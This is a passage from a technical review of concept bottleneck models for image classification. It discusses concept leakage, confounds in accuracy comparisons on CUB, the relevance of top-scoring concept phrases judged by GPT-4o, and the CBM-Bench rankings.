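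Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. The hybrid model therefore still gives its largest weights to the expected concepts, but those concepts may not account for most of the prediction, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The unnamed units evidently matter a great deal, since accuracy is almost 26 points higher with them.

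The defence applies less well to models that give each concept a single number. If "white throat" is one score, correcting it from 0.7 to 1 also erases any information about the species that the 0.7 carried. Espinosa Zarlenga's results on an animal dataset with only nine concepts are consistent with this. With L_int, jointly trained models with one probability per concept became more accurate than independent models, but their accuracy at first fell when someone corrected their concepts. CoAt-CBM and PF-CBM also reduce each concept to one number, so their leakage can't be benign in this sense unless they add a separate channel.

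Critics of leakage object that a user can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The first claim seems wrong. A hard model with a linear label predictor may be inaccurate and can't explain the true class, but its concept values and weights completely determine its prediction. With the hybrid model, a user who checks every concept still can't tell why it chose one species over another with the same concept values.

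The robot experiments also suggest that leaked information is less dependable than it appears from the accuracy figures. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on concepts that covered only six of ten foot shapes, then tested them on all ten. Leakage helped at first, with the concept embedding model reaching 85.8% accuracy and the ordinary model 77.6%. The concept embedding model's embeddings also contained the type of foot on robots with unseen shapes, since a classifier trained on those robots' embeddings could recover it 99% of the time. But a classifier trained on the familiar shapes recovered it only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, so the information was in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. Even with every listed concept corrected, the concept embedding model fell slightly short of an ordinary classifier's 88%.

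## What accuracy comparisons show

Papers on concept bottleneck models usually report class accuracy, most often on the CUB bird dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them. The next most common dataset, of animal photographs, appeared in 22. If a model with attention is the most accurate, its way of computing concept scores may be better. But its backbone, image resolution, concepts or labels may also give it an advantage.

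The table below lists CUB results from three papers. The linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on the features of a frozen backbone, without concepts.

| Model | Source of figure | Accuracy | Backbone | Input width | Concepts | Labels besides species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | CoAt-CBM paper | 85.48% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | None | None |
| LaBo | CoAt-CBM paper | 81.96% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | GPT-3 phrases | None |
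| DOT-CBM | CoAt-CBM paper | 83.76% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | Not given | Concept labels |
| HybridCBM | CoAt-CBM paper | 84.25% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | Language-model phrases, learned vectors | None |
| CoAt-CBM | CoAt-CBM paper | 89.13% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | GPT-3.5 phrases based on web descriptions | None |
| DOT-CBM | DOT-CBM paper | 85.39% | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 252 | Phrases from an earlier method, CDL | Concept labels |
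| PF-CBM | PF-CBM paper | 88.9% | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 512 | 312 CUB attributes | Attributes of each image, keypoints |

The CoAt-CBM paper doesn't give an input size, so the table assumes the usual 224 pixels for this backbone.

### DOT-CBM's two accuracies

HybridCBM is 0.49 points more accurate than DOT-CBM in the CLIP comparison. DOT-CBM's accuracy is 1.63 points higher in its own paper, and using that figure would reverse their order. Chance could also explain the 0.49-point gap, because with 5,794 test photographs and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error of one result is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 5,794), or about half a point.

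Because backbones and concept sets strongly affect accuracy, Xie and colleagues reran earlier models with their own. This makes their comparison fairer, but the ranking may still change in another setup. On CIFAR-100, they reported 85.83% accuracy for DOT-CBM and 84.10% for LaBo, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported 84.75% for DOT-CBM and 86.05% for LaBo.

PF-CBM and CoAt-CBM are almost equally accurate, but they differ in backbone, resolution, concepts and labels, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether one query per body part works as well as one query per concept. Changing the concepts alone, from 312 attributes to 112, lowers PF-CBM's accuracy to 82.8%, a larger change than the gap between HybridCBM and CoAt-CBM.

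Comparisons within one model are more informative. Xie and colleagues started with a version of DOT-CBM that has the same trainable layers but uses dot products instead of transport, and it reached 80.92% on CUB. Switching to transport with equal amounts raised this to 81.75%, adding the two priors raised it to 84.92%, and adding the projection losses raised it to 85.39%. Transport accounts for 0.83 of the 4.47 points gained, and the priors account for 3.17.

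### High accuracy with irrelevant concepts

Zhong and colleagues also trained CoAt-CBM without its contrastive concept loss, which rewards the model for scoring the phrases listed for the image's class above the others. Unlike the usual form of such a loss, theirs sums the terms for all the listed phrases before taking the logarithm, so one very high score can be enough to make the loss small.

GPT-4o judged whether each of an image's highest-scoring phrases was relevant to the image. The number of phrases judged for each image equaled the number listed for its true class.

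| Dataset | Accuracy, with loss | Accuracy, without | Relevant phrases, with loss | Relevant phrases, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.51% | 98.43% | 89.64% | 9.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.19% | 89.09% | 68.55% | 15.02% |
| CUB | 89.13% | 88.47% | 72.49% | 37.61% |
| DTD | 84.75% | 84.63% | 78.22% | 47.50% |
| Food-101 | 97.40% | 97.38% | 71.31% | 46.29% |
| SKIN-40 | 82.50% | 81.75% | 77.16% | 52.57% |

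On CIFAR-10, removing the loss changed accuracy by only 8 images in 10,000, but the share of relevant phrases fell from nine in ten to one in ten. Random phrases would come from the right class just as often if the ten classes had equally long lists. On CUB, relevance fell to about that of unmodified CLIP (36.10%).

Accuracy can't reveal this failure because the label predictor learns its weights from whatever scores it receives. Suppose "white throat" scores 0.9 for a sparrow and has a weight of 2, so it contributes 1.8 to the sparrow's total. If training instead produced a score of −0.9 and a weight of −2, the contribution would still be 1.8. Reversing the sign of the concept's score for every image and its weight for every class would leave all predictions unchanged, even though "white throat" would rank near the bottom for white-throated birds. Swapping the names of two concepts would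 also leave accuracy unchanged.

The relevance measure may therefore understate how much information the scores contain. It compares different concepts within one image, whereas the label predictor can compare one concept across images. A score that was always low for white throats and higher otherwise would identify them perfectly, but the measure would count it against the model. Measuring each concept's AUC against labels for individual images would help settle this. Either way, the highest scores would mislead a user who took them as an explanation.

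A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more relevant top phrases either. On CUB, HybridCBM was 2.3 points more accurate than LaBo, but only 35.56% of its top phrases were relevant, compared with 58.77% of LaBo's.

Xie and colleagues found another difference that standard accuracy tests do not show. They cut out the birds and gave each species its own background colour in 80% of its training photographs. When the test photographs followed the same pattern, an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 86.9% accuracy and DOT-CBM reached 87.2%. When only 30% of the test photographs had the matching colour, the ordinary model fell to 27.7% and DOT-CBM to 49.7%. Without its priors, DOT-CBM reached only 36.9%, so most of its advantage came from the priors rather than from transport.

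### GPT-4o as a judge

GPT-4o certainly makes mistakes, but random ones can't explain these drops in relevance. Suppose it accepts a share b of the relevant phrases and a smaller share a of the irrelevant ones. If the true share of relevant phrases is r, the measured share is

m = a + (b − a)r.

If two models are judged with the same error rates, the measured gap between them is (b − a) times the true gap. Since b − a is at most 1, the true gap is at least as large as the measured gap. The individual percentages are less reliable. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, CoAt-CBM's 72.49% on CUB would correspond to a true share of about 78%.

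This argument fails if the error rates differ between the models. GPT-4o may recognise a white-throated sparrow and accept "white throat" even when the bird faces away. Such mistakes would favour CoAt-CBM, because its concept loss raises the scores of phrases typical of the species whether or not the photograph shows them.

A second measure suggests that the model does produce such phrases. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether the top phrases on CUB suited the predicted class, and GPT-4o to check whether they suited the photograph. The first check found that 88.71% did, and the second found that 72.49% did. If both checks applied the same standard, at least 16% of the top phrases suited the predicted species but not the photograph.

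Other vision-language models have varied in how accurately they label concepts. Debole and colleagues compared such models' labels with the datasets' own. On CUB, LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, had a precision of about 92% but found only about 66% of the concepts present. The best model's precision and recall were just above 67% on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and barely above 30% on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects. GPT-4o is stronger than those models, but these results are a reason to check its answers against people's on each dataset.

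Alshami and colleagues ran such a check for a different task, with 45 participants and 60 concepts. Participants judged whether the image regions behind a concept shared one meaning or had several. A measure based on a vision-language model's descriptions correlated with their judgements at 0.175, compared with 0.513 for a measure based on visual similarity.

### When a bottleneck can beat a linear probe

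CoAt-CBM beats the linear probe on CUB by 3.65 points. Zhong and colleagues contrast this with other concept bottleneck models, which may give up accuracy for interpretability. But a bottleneck can beat a linear probe even if its concepts contribute nothing to the gain.

It can't do so by fitting the training images better if every step is linear. Suppose the concept scores are s = Uz + b, where z is the global embedding, and the label predictor computes Ws + c. The class logits are then

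W(Uz + b) + c = (WU)z + (Wb + c),

which is itself a linear classifier on z. A linear probe could learn the same weights, so its best possible fit to the training data is at least as good. The bottleneck may still do better on new images if it overfits less, especially when labelled images are scarce.

Attention makes the model nonlinear and gives it access to the patch tokens. Suppose each patch has two features, the first positive for a throat and negative for a belly, the second positive for white and negative for dark. One bird has a white throat (1, 1) and a dark belly (−1, −1). Another has a dark throat (1, −1) and a white belly (−1, 1). Both birds have an average patch of (0, 0), so no classifier that sees only the average can tell them apart. If a query gives each patch an attention logit of twice its first feature, the throat gets about 98% of the weight. The pooled colour is then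 0.96 for the first bird and −0.96 for the second, whether or not the query has been given a concept name.

Attention models also train more parameters than a linear probe, but extra parameters alone may not raise accuracy much. Across the datasets Zhong and colleagues used, adapting the backbone with LoRA raised the linear probe's average accuracy only from 86.80% to 87.14%, while CoAt-CBM averaged 90.00%.

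Attention has also improved accuracy in classifiers without concepts. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that attention pooling beat linear probes on average for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* found that queries contributed more to accuracy when they focused more sharply on the object. A query can therefore improve accuracy and have a convincing attention map without representing a concept.

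CoAt-CBM without its concept loss is nearly a control for this explanation. On CUB, it still beats the linear probe by 2.99 points, so at most 0.66 points of the full model's lead depend on the loss. But it keeps the text vectors, which might help on their own. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length would test that.

Concepts may contribute more when there are few training images. With one image per class, CoAt-CBM averaged 56.51% accuracy and the linear probe 51.49%. The phrase lists may supply knowledge that a single photograph doesn't, but testing this would require training the model on one image per class without the concept loss.

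### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Most bottlenecks in Zhong and colleagues' comparison are less accurate than the linear probe on CUB. HybridCBM loses 1.2 points, LaBo 3.5 and Label-free CBM 6.5. *V2C-CBM* (2025) reports a loss of 1.5 points on CUB with the same type of backbone, from 84.5% to 83.0%, but a gain of 0.2 points on ImageNet.

Small accuracy losses are hard to interpret because the baseline varies. The two papers' linear probes differ by a point on CUB. The probe can also use better features than the bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* points out that LaBo's linear probe uses CLIP's image features before they are projected into the space shared with text, whereas its concept scores use the projected features. If the projection loses information, any resulting drop in accuracy is therefore counted as part of the bottleneck's loss.

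These figures also come from models whose scores can leak information about the class. To estimate how much accuracy the concepts allow, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers on the workers' yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. The best one, a small neural network, identified the species only 37.5% of the time. The concepts might allow higher accuracy than this, because the annotations contain mistakes and don't record the degree to which an image shows a property. But 37.5% is so far below the usual accuracies that the annotated concepts alone are unlikely to explain them.

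The audit then measured how accurately a classifier could recover the species from predicted concept scores. Species accuracy was 72% with an ordinary ResNet-50. Restricting the network to small image patches lowered it to 43%, close to what the true attributes allow. Training with the class loss raised species accuracy again but reduced concept accuracy. On CUB, limiting the scores to the annotated concepts would therefore probably reduce species accuracy much more than most published comparisons suggest. The original knee X-ray models lost no accuracy, so the loss depends on how well the concepts cover the task.

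Accuracy before anyone uses the concepts may also be the wrong measure. For models that assist experts, Skirzyński and colleagues propose the gain

accuracy of the bottleneck after corrections − accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

A concept bottleneck model that is initially three points less accurate than another is still worth using if correcting a few of its concept scores makes it the more accurate of the two. Corrections may reduce a model's accuracy if its initial advantage came from leakage, meaning that its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

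### Rankings on the same backbone

Alshami and colleagues' benchmark, CBM-Bench, published in November 2026, removes many of these confounds. It trains six models on the same ResNet-50 backbone with the same concept labels and averages the results over three runs. The six are an ordinary model, a concept embedding model, three hard models and a minimal model. One of the hard models is autoregressive and predicts concepts one after another, while the other two are stochastic and learn how concepts vary together. The minimal model adds noise to each score and pulls the score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent.

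The table shows the results on CUB. Grounding is the share of Grad-CAM attribution inside the annotated region. The last column shows the average accuracy as Alshami and colleagues removed concepts one by one, starting with those that affected the true class most. A low value means the prediction depends on a few concepts.

| Model | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Grounding | Average accuracy during removal |
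|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 74% | 72% | 26% | 11% |
| Concept embedding | 73% | 96% | 40% | 47% |
| Stochastic, amortized | 73% | 96% | 37% | 7% |
| Stochastic, global | 73% | 96% | 34% | 7% |
| Autoregressive | 72% | 96% | 38% | 9% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 95% | 28% | 10% |
| No bottleneck | 73% | – | – | – |

The minimal model ranks first for class accuracy but last for concept accuracy and grounding. Always predicting "absent" would give higher concept accuracy, although a badly placed threshold might explain part of the gap. On Pascal-Part, the minimal model also had the highest class accuracy (83%) and the lowest concept accuracy (77%). The concept embedding model and the two stochastic models have the same class and concept accuracy on CUB, but the concept embedding model stays far more accurate than the other two as concepts are removed.

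The grounding ranking is less reliable than the others because it changes with the attribution method. On CUB, the rankings from Grad-CAM and the pixel-times-gradient method had almost no correlation (−0.03). Alshami and colleagues don't combine the measures into a single ranking, and recommend choosing those that matter for a given use.

None of these six models computes its scores by attention or patch matching, and CBM-Bench doesn't include CoAt-CBM, DOT-CBM, PF-CBM or BotCL. Two models with their own spatial maps, SALF-CBM and CFM, are in a separate group of five that need no concept labels. These five keep their original backbones, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

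Alshami and colleagues checked whether the image regions that most strongly activated each concept in these models looked alike or split into visually distinct groups. On COCO, 33% of CFM's concepts split, the lowest share of the five models, while SALF-CBM had the highest at 65%. Local maps evidently don't guarantee consistent concepts. The two models also learn their concepts differently, CFM with a sparse autoencoder and SALF-CBM from red circles, and this difference could matter more than the maps.
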